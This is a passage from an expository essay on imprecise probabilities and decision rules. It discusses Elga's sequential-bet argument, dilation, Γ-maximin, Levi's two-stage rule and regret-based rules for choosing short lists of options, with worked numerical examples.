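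The first two replies seem right to me, but they leave impartial altruists with no guidance from their main goal. Other reasons, such as a duty, can settle the choice only if the agent considers them separately, after consequences have failed to decide. If a duty instead counts for 5 on the same scale as the consequences, the total still runs from well below zero to well above it. DiGiovanni admits that it is tricky to stop the indecision from spreading to the agent's other reasons.

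### What forced answers do

People who design automated rules, for example to decide who gets a donated kidney, often ask the public to choose between pairs of cases and don't let them answer "undecided". *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) studies how this affects the results. The indecision in that paper comes from conflicting values, not from imprecise probabilities, but the question about forced answers is the same.

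In transcripts of 20 interviews about kidney allocation, each with three comparisons, 18 people showed some sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, and eight did so in at least two comparisons. One person had to choose between a patient with a dependent and ten more years to live and a patient with no dependents and twenty more years to live, and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

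Flanigan and Si then simulated people who weigh five features of each candidate. Their model adds up the weighted evidence for each side separately. If the total is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total reaches the threshold but the difference between the sides is less than a set fraction of the total, the person is in conflict. With the threshold and the fraction both at 0.25, scores of 0.30 and 0.25 produce conflict, because the difference of 0.05 is less than a quarter of 0.55. Scores of 0.05 and 0.02 produce indifference, and scores of 0.40 and 0.10 produce a clear choice. Both indifference and conflict persist after a small improvement to one side, so that test doesn't distinguish them, but the total does.

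A learning algorithm that assumed nobody was ever undecided tried to recover the weights from forced answers. Flanigan and Si varied how the simulated people answered when undecided, and measured how much value the learned rule lost, as a share of the gap between the best and worst choices:

| Answer when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| follow the most important feature that decides | 1.1% | 17% |
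| pick the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses were small, but the learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. When people favoured candidates like themselves, the algorithm counted this bias as a considered value. In these simulations, a forced answer therefore records whatever the person does to get past the question, rather than a hidden preference.

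Letting people say "undecided" greatly reduced the error in the weights. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale where the maximum is 2, compared with 0.34 when the algorithm discarded the undecided answers and 0.16 when people gave forced answers that fitted the algorithm's assumptions perfectly. An undecided answer narrows down the weights because it shows that the two sides are nearly balanced. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference had almost no effect. Forced answers did better only when people were undecided about nearly everything. The simulations assume that people report indecision accurately, and Flanigan and Si note that real people might overuse the option to save effort.

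Experiments with real choices also support allowing deferral. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues required one group to choose a good from every menu and let another group defer at a small cost. The second group's choices were generally more consistent. This may be partly because people deferred on the hardest menus, but that is also a reason to let them defer. The standard model of rational choice explained the second group's behaviour less well than a model in which people have incomplete preferences and choose only when one option is best.

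A person who chooses several options may be indifferent between them rather than undecided. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose as many goods as they liked from each of 50 menus. Most came close to maximising utility and were indifferent between at least some of the goods.

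## Sequences of choices and the charge of sure loss

An undecided agent who has to act can take any option that the decision rule leaves open. Nobody can show that a single pick was a mistake, but several picks can together have a bad result, and Elga bases his case for precise probabilities on this possibility.

### Elga's two bets

Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow, and write each bet as (payoff if H, payoff if not H). Elga offers the agent bet A, (-10, 15), and then, as soon as the agent has answered, bet B, (15, -10). The agent knows about both offers in advance, learns nothing about H between them and cares only about the payoffs. Accepting both bets yields a gain of 5 whether or not it rains.

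If p is the probability of H, A has an expectation of 15 - 25p and B has an expectation of 25p - 10. An agent with a single probability wants A when p is below 0.6 and B when p is above 0.4, and so always wants at least one of them. If p instead ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expectation of A ranges from 12.5 down to -5 and that of B from -7.5 up to 10. E-admissibility and maximality then let the agent accept or refuse each bet when it is offered alone. An agent who refuses both gets nothing, whereas accepting both would have yielded 5 for certain.

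Reversing the signs turns the missed gain into a loss. Suppose the agent is offered (10, -15) and then (-15, 10). The first bet has an expectation of 5 at p = 0.8, and the second has an expectation of 7.5 at p = 0.1, so the agent may accept both and lose 5 whatever the weather. Elga therefore presents the argument as a variant of the Dutch book, a series of bets accepted one by one that together guarantee a loss.

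The particular numbers don't matter. A ticket that pays 25 if H is true has a lower prevision of 2.5 and an upper prevision of 20. Taking B means buying this ticket for 10, and taking A means selling it for 15. As the previous section showed, every agent with an Archimedean choice function who does not maximise expected utility is undecided over such a range of prices for some gamble. We can then offer the agent the chance to buy that gamble at one price in the range and sell it at a higher one, so Elga's argument applies to all these agents.

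### Whole plans and single steps

The agent has four possible plans:

| Plan | Expectation | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| accept A only | 15 - 25p | 12.5 | 2.5 | -5 |
| accept B only | 25p - 10 | -7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent picks one of these plans at the start and carries it out. Accepting only A is best when p is at most 0.4, accepting both when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and accepting only B when p is at least 0.6, so E-admissibility keeps these three plans. E-admissibility and maximality reject the plan of refusing both, because accepting both is better by 5 under every probability. The choice function generated by any family of lower previsions also rejects it, since every coherent lower prevision assigns the value 5 to a sure gain of 5.

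The outcome changes if the agent decides about B only when B comes up. After accepting A, the agent chooses between 5 for certain and A alone. After refusing A, the agent chooses between B and nothing. Both rules leave both options open in each case, so they allow an agent who has refused A to refuse B as well.

Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, study this difference for choice functions in general. They call a solution subtree perfect if, at every later point, it agrees with what the rule recommends for the rest of the problem alone. The whole-plan solution to Elga's problem fails this test. Once the agent has refused A, the only plan the rule permits is to accept B, but the rule makes B optional when applied to the remaining choice alone. Huntley and Troffaes prove that a choice function gives subtree perfect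 solutions in all problems only if it ranks all the options, with ties allowed. Any rule that leaves agents undecided must therefore fail the test in some sequence of choices.

An agent can still find the good plans by working backwards. They start with the last choices, discard what the rule rejects there, and compare the remaining plans at the choice before. In Elga's problem, the agent discards nothing at the last choices, then compares all four plans and discards refusing both A and B. Huntley and Troffaes show that this method can succeed without a full ranking. When it succeeds, every surviving plan makes acceptable choices at each later point, but some acceptable later choices, such as refusing B after refusing A, belong to no surviving plan. Even a rule that doesn't meet the conditions for working backwards can help with the computation. *Normal form backward induction for decision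 trees with coherent lower previsions* (Huntley and Troffaes 2011) shows that working backwards with interval dominance never discards a maximal plan.

### The premise

Elga's argument needs the premise that a rational agent in this situation accepts at least one bet. Elga supports it only by asking readers to imagine vividly someone who refuses both. The premise is attractive because accepting both bets pays more than refusing both in every state. But Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that the usual ban on dominated options does not imply it, because the agent never faces a choice between "both" and "neither". The agent decides about A with B still to come, and after refusing A can no longer get the certain gain of 5 from accepting both.

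Some defenders of imprecise beliefs reject the premise. Elga quotes Levi, who denies that an agent must judge two separate decisions by the same probability. Elga also quotes Seidenfeld's anecdote about General George C. Marshall, who reportedly defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1:2. Seidenfeld comments that cowards may be rational.

Anyone who accepts the premise but wants to keep imprecise beliefs has to connect the two choices. One proposal is that acting narrows the agent's credal set. Refusing A removes every probability that makes A the better choice, which leaves 0.6 to 0.8. B has an expectation of at least 5 throughout that range, so the agent takes B. Elga objects that opinions should not change without evidence. If it is reasonable for me to wear either a poncho or a suede jacket, putting on the poncho should not make me confident that it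 will rain.

Another proposal leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged but has an agent who refuses A plan to accept B and stick to that plan. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, Sally has refused A and now has to decide about B. In another, she is offered only B. Accepting B has the same consequences in both situations, and so does refusing it. Sally's beliefs are also the same in both. Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept B in one situation and leave it optional in the other. If breaking a plan costs Sally nothing, a rule against breaking plans is unfounded. Elga makes the same objection to a principle that forbids refusing both A and B but permits each refusal on its own.

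Sally's case is a good argument against saying that she must accept B, but it does not show that she has any difficulty accepting it. Philosophers usually argue about keeping plans in cases where the person would now prefer to do something else. Sally has no such preference, because her beliefs permit her to accept B anyway, so she can follow her plan without ever doing something she regards as worse.

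In longer sequences too, an agent can pick one probability from the credal set and maximise expected utility under it throughout. Each choice is then E-admissible, and so is the whole plan. E-admissibility and maximality therefore never force an agent into a plan that another plan beats under every probability. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They suggest that a decision theory should exclude sequences in which a sure loss is obligatory, but not those in which it is only permitted.

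Elga can reply that someone who refuses both bets has still made a mistake, and that a theory which permits each refusal cannot explain what the mistake is. The complaint is fair, but the solution is to coordinate the two choices with a plan, not to require a precise probability for rain.

### Can the agent predict the next choice?

Chandler also questions Elga's calculations, which value each bet as if the other did not exist, but the agent's gain from A depends on what they later do about B. Chandler therefore weakens Elga's principle by adding the assumptions that the agent is certain they will choose rationally when B comes up, knows their own credal set, and knows that their opinion of H will not change and that they will remember what they did about A.

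With these assumptions, Γ-maximin satisfies the principle. The agent foresees accepting B if they accept A and refusing B otherwise, so the choice about A is between 5 and 0. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the original argument does not work against this rule.

E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance violate even Chandler's weaker principle. Suppose the agent expects to accept B with probability 1/2, whatever happens with A. At p = 0.8, accepting A is worth 0, the average of 5 and -5, while refusing A is worth 5, the average of 10 and 0. The agent may therefore refuse A, and may then refuse B because B has an expectation of -7.5 at p = 0.1. Chandler's defence helps Γ-maximin but not the rules that families of lower previsions generate.

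Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that looking ahead helps. An agent with imprecise beliefs is undecided over a range of prices, and at any price in that range could easily have decided differently with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani considers this instability a mark of imprecise belief. If that is right, the agent cannot foresee what they will do about B, and so cannot use the reasoning that saves Γ-maximin.

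Mahtani extends the point to choices at different times. A bookmaker offers an agent two tickets that each pay 1 if H is true, one priced at 0.50 and the other at 0.51, and the agent buys both on a whim. The wind blows the betting slips away, so five minutes later the bookmaker repeats the offer, and this time the agent buys neither. This seems harmless, but the proposal that acting narrows beliefs would forbid it, because buying at 0.51 rules out every probability below 0.51.

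Mahtani therefore asks for a rule that allows such changes but forbids refusing both of Elga's bets. A requirement to stick to plans could do this if it applied only when the agent has reason to treat several choices as parts of one undertaking. It would then cover Elga's bets but not the lost betting slips. Mahtani acknowledges that the case of Sally remains an objection to any such requirement.

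### Identifying with one probability

Sarah Moss compares an agent with imprecise beliefs to someone in a moral dilemma. In a "credal dilemma", the agent identifies with one probability in the set and maximises expected utility under it. The agent may later change their mind and identify with another, but Moss holds that this happens rarely, and not as a strategy.

Someone who identifies with p = 0.7 refuses A, which has an expectation of -2.5, and accepts B, which has an expectation of 7.5. To refuse both, Elga's agent would have to identify with a probability of at least 0.6 when offered A and at most 0.4 when offered B, and so change their mind in the few seconds between the offers. The account therefore explains why we expect people to take at least one bet, and why the same person may bet differently next week.

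Lennertz (2022) considers any rule that always makes a person act on one particular probability in the set, and asks why that probability isn't simply the person's own precise probability. Moss can reply that the person's beliefs do not determine which probability to identify with, and that the identification can change. That is a real difference over a lifetime, but within Elga's sequence a person who identifies with 0.7 behaves exactly like someone whose precise probability is 0.7.

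Rohan Sud's forward-looking rule forbids any step that belongs to an inadmissible sequence. Refusing A could lead to refusing both bets, so the agent must accept A, after which every continuation is admissible. The case of Sally does not count against this rule, because the rule constrains only the choice about A, and refusing A when B is still to come is different from refusing A when it is the only bet. But the rule also forbids accepting only B, which is the best plan if p is above 0.6. If the bets came in the opposite order, the rule would require the agent to accept B instead. An agent who can be trusted to follow a plan does not need this restriction.

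### Bradley's counterexample

Bradley (2019) argues in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* that the rules of Moss and Sud, and Rinard's view that refusing both bets is determinately impermissible, succeed with Elga's bets but fail elsewhere. The example again uses Ellsberg's urn, now with 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones. Someone will draw a marble, put it back and draw again. Before either draw, the agent chooses between bets I and II on the first marble, and then between III and IV on the second. Let b be the probability of blue, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

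| Bet | Pays 1 if | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| I | the first marble is red | 1/3 |
| II | the first marble is blue | b |
| III | the second marble is not blue | 1 - b |
| IV | the second marble is not red | 2/3 |

Many people choose I and then IV, the bets with known chances, which together have an expectation of 1. As in Levi's discussion of the urn, no single probability makes this pair uniquely best. If b is below 1/3, I and III have a higher expectation, 4/3 - b, and if b is above 1/3, II and IV do, with b + 2/3. An agent who identifies with one value of b therefore won't choose I and IV, except by breaking ties. Rinard's view and Sud's rule exclude the pair for the same reason.

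A tie doesn't explain the pattern either. Suppose there is a third choice, between bet I and a bet that pays 1.03 if the first marble is blue. Someone who dislikes unknown chances may well choose I, then IV, then I again. These choices would require b to be, in turn, at most 1/3, at least 1/3 and at most about 0.324, which is impossible. Bradley also cites experiments in which tie-breaking could not account for people's choices, but notes that the evidence on how common this aversion is remains mixed.

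When applied to each choice separately, E-admissibility and maximality permit choosing I and then IV, and Γ-maximin requires it. Because the proposals of Moss, Rinard and Sud link the choices to a single probability, they work well for Elga's bets but badly for the urn.

The two problems are more alike than they look. If bet II comes with a sure bonus of 0.01, II and III together have an expectation of 1.01 whatever b is, because the unknown chances cancel out, while I and IV together still have an expectation of 1. Someone who chooses I and IV because their chances are known therefore gives up 0.01 in expectation under every probability, just as someone who refuses both of Elga's bets gives up 5. If the agent had to choose a whole plan, E-admissibility and maximality would reject the plan of choosing I and IV.

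Elga's bets are on the same event, so taking both guarantees a gain, whereas II and III depend on different draws and may both lose. Bradley suggests that defenders of the three rules might build on this difference. But it should not matter to an agent who values gambles by their expectations, because payoffs are already in units of utility. So anyone who finds it reasonable to stick to known chances despite the bonus has a reason to doubt Elga's premise, and anyone sure of the premise should regard the choices from the urn as a mistake too.

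### When learning widens the credal set

Sequences also matter when the agent can learn something between choices. With a single probability, learning can make the agent less certain, but not for every possible result. With a credal set, every possible result can widen the range of probabilities for an event, which is called dilation.

Let the probability p of some claim H again range from 0.1 to 0.8. A friend who knows whether H is true tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports only whether it "matches" H, meaning that it landed heads and H is true, or tails and H is false. The probability of a match is 0.5p + 0.5(1 - p), which is 0.5 whatever p is.

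- If the coin matches, the probability of heads is 0.5p divided by 0.5, which is p. It now ranges from 0.1 to 0.8.
- If the coin does not match, the probability of heads is 1 - p. It now ranges from 0.2 to 0.9.

The agent had a precise opinion about the coin and loses it whichever report arrives. The report connects the coin with H. After a report of a match, "the coin landed heads" and "H is true" are either both true or both false, so the agent must have the same opinion of each. Critics such as Roger White find the loss of precision absurd, because the report seems to carry no information about the coin. But it would be stranger to keep a probability of 0.5 for heads and a range from 0.1 to 0.8 for H.

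### Refusing free information

The statistician I. J. Good showed that someone who maximises expected utility under a single probability never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Dilation can break this guarantee. Suppose the agent can take a bet on the coin that pays 7 on heads and -3 on tails. Without the report, the bet's expectation is 2, and the agent takes it. After a match, the expectation is 10p - 3, which runs from -2 to 5. After a mismatch, it is 7 - 10p, which runs from 6 down to -1. The agent may therefore refuse the bet after either report.

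We can list the agent's plans for responding to the report, as with Elga's bets:

| Plan after hearing the report | Expectation | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| take the bet either way | 2 | p is from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| take it only after a match | 5p - 1.5 | p is at least 0.7 |
| take it only after a mismatch | 3.5 - 5p | p is at most 0.3 |
| refuse it either way | 0 | never |

Hearing the report and taking the bet in either case is worth 2 under every probability. For any single value of p, the best plan is therefore worth at least 2, and the report does no harm. Among whole plans, E-admissibility and maximality reject only the plan of refusing the bet in either case. An agent who can hold to a plan therefore has no reason to avoid the report and should not pay even 0.1 to do so.

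Suppose instead that the agent decides only after hearing the report, and expects to take the bet half the time, whatever the report. Hearing the report is then worth 1 under every probability, while not hearing it is worth 2. The agent should decline the free information and would pay an amount less than 1 to avoid it.

Someone with a single probability can have a similar reason to avoid evidence, for example if they expect to panic at a diagnosis and choose badly. The undecided agent's case is odder, because they expect to lose through choices that are all permissible.

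Bradley and Steele distinguish obligatory losses from merely permitted ones. Γ-maximin makes the loss obligatory, because the lowest expectation of the bet is negative after either report and the agent must refuse it. An agent who foresees this would pay any amount below 2 not to hear the report. Elga's errata credit Seidenfeld with showing that the rule can require such payments. E-admissibility and maximality do not require the agent to refuse the bet, so whether the report is worth hearing depends on how far the agent can rely on their own later choices. I think this makes these two rules more defensible than Γ-maximin on this point, though the agent still needs some way of holding to a plan.

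### Treating each moment's beliefs separately

Fischer (2025), in *Time-slice Bayesianism as a potential solution to the problem of dilation*, argues that dilation looks absurd partly because we think of today's beliefs as yesterday's beliefs plus an update. Fischer proposes that an agent's beliefs at any time depend directly on all the evidence available at that time and on a fundamental prior set of credences. Every probability is therefore conditional and not tied to a particular time. In the coin example, the agent has one opinion about heads given no report and another given a match, so there is no change of opinion to defend.

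Fischer's proposal changes how we describe dilation but not the numbers. If the agent has forgotten nothing, conditioning the prior set on all the evidence at once gives the same result as updating step by step. The probability of heads still ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 after a match, and an agent who refuses the bet after either report still gives up an expectation of 2. The proposal therefore bears on the complaint that dilation is an unreasonable way to form beliefs, and much less on the complaint that it leads to bad choices.

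Hedden defends a more radical view in *Time-Slice Rationality* that would also answer the complaint about choices. He argues that, for judging rationality, the relation between one person at two times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. If Ann refuses A and Ben refuses B, together they miss a sure gain of 5, but it may be that neither was irrational. On Hedden's view, the same could be true of one agent who refuses A and then B, which would undermine Elga's premise.

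However, this defence also applies to some people with precise beliefs. Elga allows that the same evidence may permit several precise opinions. If it permits both 0.7 and 0.3, someone could hold 0.7 when offered bet A and 0.3 when offered bet B, with no new evidence in between, and refuse both. If only the beliefs and choices at each moment count, that person has done nothing wrong either.

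## Rules that narrow the choice further

E-admissibility and maximality can leave an agent with several options. Many people want a rule that narrows these to one, or at least to a short list. De Bock's representation theorem implies that a rule that always settles the choice must either use a single probability or violate one of the theorem's conditions, usually translation invariance or Sen's alpha.

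### The highest lowest expectation

Γ-maximin compares options only by their lowest expectations, and it violates translation invariance. With a coin of unknown bias, an agent using this rule rejects the bet (10, -5) but accepts it if they already hold (-10, 5), because the two bets cancel out.

A defender of the rule can say that hedging is a good reason to accept a bet. But then whether the rule favors a bet on the coin depends on everything else the agent stands to gain or lose from the toss. An agent who chooses by a family of lower previsions can ignore those other gains and losses, because they cancel when one option is subtracted from another.

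Bradley shows that Γ-maximin also violates independence. Someone will roll a fair die and toss a coin of unknown bias. If the die lands even, the agent receives (0, 6) on the coin. If it lands odd, the agent receives either c = (10, 0) or d = (2, 8), whichever they chose beforehand. The choice makes no difference when the die lands even, so it seems that the agent should choose as if they were simply offered c or d. Γ-maximin then favours d, whose lowest expectation is 2, over c, whose lowest expectation is 0. But if we average over the die, choosing c gives (5, 3) and choosing d gives (1, 7), with lowest expectations of 3 and 1, so the rule favours c.

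Averaging over the die halves both options and adds (0, 3) to each. Halving never changes what Γ-maximin chooses, so the reversal comes entirely from the addition and is another failure of translation invariance. The reversal can also occur without complete ignorance. If the probability p of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the lowest expectations of c and d are 3 and 4.4 without the die, but 3.6 and 3.4 with it.

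An agent who follows the rule chooses c before the roll but would prefer d after seeing an odd number. In the original example, an agent who foresees this would pay any amount below 2 to make the first choice binding, much as they might pay to avoid free information.

The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a version of Γ-maximin as the rule for rational choice. As Elga describes it, each probability in the set has a degree of reliability, and the agent judges each option by its lowest expectation among the sufficiently reliable probabilities. Gärdenfors and Sahlin count it as an advantage that their rule ranks all the options and so satisfies both alpha and beta.

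### Security as a secondary goal

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, objects that Γ-maximin, which ranks options by their lowest expectation, can favour an option that no probability supports. Let p take any value from 0 to 1, and let the menu contain (55, -45), (-45, 55) and the status quo, which is worth 0. The two gambles' expectations add up to 10 at every p, so one of them is always worth at least 5. Γ-maximin still picks the status quo, because each gamble has a lowest expectation of -45.

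Levi's rule has two stages. The agent first discards every option that is not E-admissible. If several remain, the agent may then choose the most secure one, for example the one whose lowest expectation is highest. Here the status quo drops out at the first stage, and the two gambles tie at the second. If both gambles pay 10 less in each state, they become (45, -55) and (-55, 45), and the status quo is best when p is between 0.45 and 0.55. It now passes the first stage and is the most secure option at the second. Maximality keeps all three options on both menus. Levi counts this against maximality, which depends only on whether one option beats another and not on the sizes of the differences.

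The two-stage rule violates alpha. Suppose the options on a coin of unknown bias are t = (10, 0) and u = (3, 3), and let p be the probability of the first outcome. Both are E-admissible, since t is best when p is at least 0.3 and u is best when p is at most 0.3. The security stage then selects u, whose lowest expectation is 3, over t, whose lowest expectation is 0. Now add v = (-1, 8), which has expectation 8 - 9p. At every p, either t or v has an expectation of at least 80/19, or about 4.2, so u is no longer E-admissible. The security stage now selects t over v, whose lowest expectation is -1. The agent therefore rejects t when the only alternative is u, but chooses it when v is also available.

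Levi accepts this result. Alpha is compelling if choices reveal how the agent ranks the options all things considered, but indeterminate probabilities do not provide such a ranking. Levi also does not regard the second stage as pessimism. By then the agent's beliefs cannot narrow the choice further, and someone who looks for security is acting on a secondary part of their goals and values, not treating the least favourable probability as the true one.

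Levi also makes the second stage optional and allows security to be measured in different ways. For example, if p can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, (10, 0) and (1, 5) are both E-admissible. (10, 0) has the higher minimum expectation, 3 against 2.6, but (1, 5) has the higher minimum payoff, 1 against 0.

Walley also treats the lowest expectation as an optional secondary criterion, but applies it to the maximal options. When the credal set is closed, every Γ-maximin option is maximal, so this gives the same result as applying Γ-maximin to the whole menu. On Levi's menu of (55, -45), (-45, 55) and the status quo, Gärdenfors and Sahlin therefore require the status quo, Walley permits it and Levi forbids it.

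Security may not be as harmless as a tie-breaker. E-admissibility explains why it is reasonable to bet on red in Ellsberg's urn, but not why many people firmly prefer red to black, even when black pays slightly more. Security, as the second stage, explains this preference, since red has the higher minimum expectation. It is hard to say whether the preference comes from a person's beliefs or their attitude to risk. The payoffs are in units of utility, so they should already include ordinary risk aversion. The minimum expectation adds something only when the person has more than one probability, which suggests that security is a response to the indeterminacy itself.

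The second stage also does more than fill gaps in a ranking. In the example with the die, c and d are both E-admissible whether or not the die is included, so the choice depends on security both times, and the rule selects d without the die and c with it. As Bradley notes, the two-stage rule violates independence too. Someone may still find it plausible, but it departs further from expected utility than a rule that only leaves some options unranked.

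### Acting on a representative probability

A simpler rule replaces the whole set with one probability. Elga considers the midpoint rule: if an agent's probability for a claim H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the agent bets as if it were 0.45. A ticket that pays 100 if H is true is then worth exactly 45 to the agent, although its expectation ranges from 10 to 80. As long as every bet is about H, the rule maximizes expected utility with a single probability, so it violates none of De Bock's conditions.

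Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having an interval. The agent had an interval because the evidence did not single out a probability, and it would be strange if the same evidence singled out an exact price. An agent whose probability runs from 0.44 to 0.46 would also pay up to 45, so the extra uncertainty makes no difference to any bet on H. The midpoint also depends on the scale. Expressed as odds, the same interval runs from 1/9 to 4, and its midpoint is about 2.06, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67.

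Elga originally claimed that people who follow the midpoint rule always bet as if they had precise probabilities. He withdrew this claim in errata, crediting Sarah Moss with a counterexample. Suppose there are three possible states and an agent knows nothing about which is true. The probability of each then runs from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.5. The agent will pay 0.49 for each of three tickets that pay 1 in different states, and so spend 1.47 to receive exactly 1.

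The midpoint rule belongs to a class that Bradley discusses, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz. These rules value an option at α times its lowest expectation plus (1 - α) times its highest, for some fixed α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives Γ-maximin, and setting it to 1/2 gives the midpoint rule. When a coin's bias is unknown, these rules all value a bet on one head and a bet on ten heads in a row equally, because each bet's expectation ranges from 0 to 1.

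Averaging whole probability functions, rather than the interval for each event separately, always gives a coherent result. In the three-state example, it would give each state 1/3. But Elga's objection about the evidence still applies, and Bradley doubts that an averaged opinion can account for the choices people make in Ellsberg's urn problem.

A person can also act on a number without believing it. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* compares this to planning a building project on the assumption that every subcontractor will charge the top of the range they quoted. The planner need not believe this, and might assume something else for another purpose. This answers part of Elga's objection, since the number comes from the purpose, not the evidence. But it also means there is no general rule for choosing the number.

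The accepted probability may even lie outside the agent's set. In one of Moss's puzzles, an agent thinks that the probability of some claim is either 0.01 or 0.99, and can either guess whether it is true or phone a friend. A correct guess pays 1, a wrong one pays 0, and phoning guarantees 0.95. Under either probability, the better guess has an expectation of 0.99, so E-admissibility rejects phoning. An agent who accepts 0.5 will phone, and *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* regards this as reasonable. That seems right to me, at least if one of the two probabilities is correct and the agent doesn't know which.

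### Minimising regret

Bradley briefly describes another rule, based on regret. An option's regret under a probability is how far its expectation falls below that of the best option on the menu. The rule chooses the option whose largest regret over the credal set is smallest.

Take l = (10, -5), m = (-5, 10) and the status quo n, on a coin of unknown bias. When all three are available, l has a regret of 15 at p = 0, where m is worth 10 and l is worth -5. By symmetry, m has a regret of 15 at p = 1. The largest regret for n is 10, so the rule chooses n, although n is not best under any probability. When only l and n are available, the largest regret is 5 for l and 10 for n, so the rule chooses l. Removing m therefore changes the choice from n to l, which violates alpha.

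Regret depends only on differences between options, so the rule satisfies translation invariance. It also rejects Bradley's almost dominated bet on ten heads with a bonus of 0.01, which all four earlier rules permit. The largest regret is 0.69 for that bet and 0.01 for the bet on one head.

With l, m and n, the four ways of narrowing the choice give four different patterns:

| Rule | From l and n | From l, m and n | Condition broken |
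|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | n | n | translation invariance |
| E-admissibility, then lowest expectation | n | l and m | alpha and translation invariance |
| midpoint of the interval | l | l and m | none for a coin, as it uses p = 0.5 |
| smallest maximum regret | l | n | alpha |

### Lists with a maximum length

Some decision-makers don't need a single answer, only a list short enough to examine. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, use regret to build rules that never return more than k options, where the decision-maker sets k in advance. The regret of keeping u instead of v is the upper prevision of v - u, the most that the agent could expect to gain by switching. They score each possible list in one of two ways:

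- The anchor score looks for the single option on the list that holds up best against everything left off. It is that option's largest regret towards any omitted option.
- The cover score compares each omitted option with whichever option on the list is the best substitute for it. It is the largest regret that remains.

Nakharutai and colleagues call these the minimax and maximin criteria. Under either one, the rule picks the list with the lowest score. If that score is negative, the list contains every maximal option, and the rule returns only those.

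With a limit of one, both scores reduce to the largest regret of a single option, so both rules return n from l, m and n. With a limit of two, both return l and m, because this omits only n, and the regret of keeping l or m instead of n is at most 5. The status quo, n, is the best list of one but isn't on the best list of two, so we can't build the best list by starting with the best option and adding to it.

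Nakharutai and colleagues prove that both rules always return at least one maximal option, and that with a limit of one they return nothing else. Longer lists may also include options that maximality rejects. They tested how often this happens on 500 random problems, each with 20 options, of which six were maximal. The table gives the share of lists that contained only maximal options:

| Maximum length | Anchor score | Cover score |
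|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 73.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 100% |
| 6 | 44.0% | 100% |

Anchor lists give poor results because of how we find the best one. For each option, we rank the others by how much the agent could regret not having them. The best list consists of one well-chosen anchor and the k - 1 options ranked highest for that anchor. An option can be much better than the anchor under some probability but worse than a third option under every probability, so the list may include it although it isn't maximal.

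The cover score avoids this because every option on the list can help. If the limit is at least the number of maximal options, the best cover list always contains all of them, since every other option loses to a maximal one. In another test, with ten maximal options and a limit of ten, the anchor list was certain to contain all ten in only 28% of cases.

The disadvantage of the cover score is that it takes more computation than the anchor list, which needs little more than a table of regrets for all pairs of options. Finding the best cover list is equivalent to choosing k points in a network so that every other point is directly linked to one of them, and no fast general method is known for that problem. For short lists we can try them all. With 20 options and a limit of three, there are 1,140 lists to try.

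Nakharutai and colleagues also give an example in which a classifier decides which of three labels apply to an item and loses 1 for each mistake. The probabilities that the labels apply lie between 0.4 and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.1 and 0.7 respectively, and all eight possible answers are maximal. With a limit of two answers, the anchor score returns "only the first label" and its opposite, "only the second and third". The cover score returns "only the first label" and "the first and third", which differ only in the most uncertain label. I find the second list more useful, because the user can see from it which label to check.

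When a rule limits how many options an agent can list, leaving an option out does not necessarily mean rejecting it. On De Bock and de Cooman's reading, an agent who rejects an option holds that something better is available. If the list has room for only two options, however, the agent may leave out a third while being undecided between it and both of the others. It would therefore be a mistake to infer the agent's beliefs from such omissions as if they were rejections.

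### When the forecaster is undecided

Sometimes one person supplies probabilities and another acts on them. To obtain honest probabilities, the decision-maker can use a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a forecaster with a single probability expects to earn the most by reporting it. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no such formula works for sets of probabilities, as others had proved in similar settings.

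The cause is the forecaster's indecision. Someone who puts the probability of rain between 0.5 and 0.7 prefers one report to another only if its expected payment is higher under every probability in that range. Suppose a payment formula made honesty at least as good as any other report, for every forecaster and under every probability in the forecaster's set. A completely ignorant forecaster's set includes certainty of rain and certainty of no rain, so a report of complete ignorance must pay at least as much as any other report, whether or not it rains. But the forecaster with the range from 0.5 to 0.7 must expect at least as much from reporting that range as from claiming ignorance. Both conditions hold only if the two reports pay the same as each other, whether or not it rains. Every report must therefore earn the same payment, so nobody has a reason to be honest.

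In Singh and colleagues' solution, the decision-maker resolves their indecision by announcing a rule for combining the expectations under the reported probabilities, such as taking their average or minimum, and acting on the result. The forecaster receives a fixed fee and a share of the decision-maker's payoff, and uses the same rule to value this payment. Honest reporting is then never worse than misreporting, but it may not be strictly better. For example, if the decision-maker averages the two ends of the range, a report of exactly 0.6 leads to the same action as a report of 0.5 to 0.7, and so earns the same payment.

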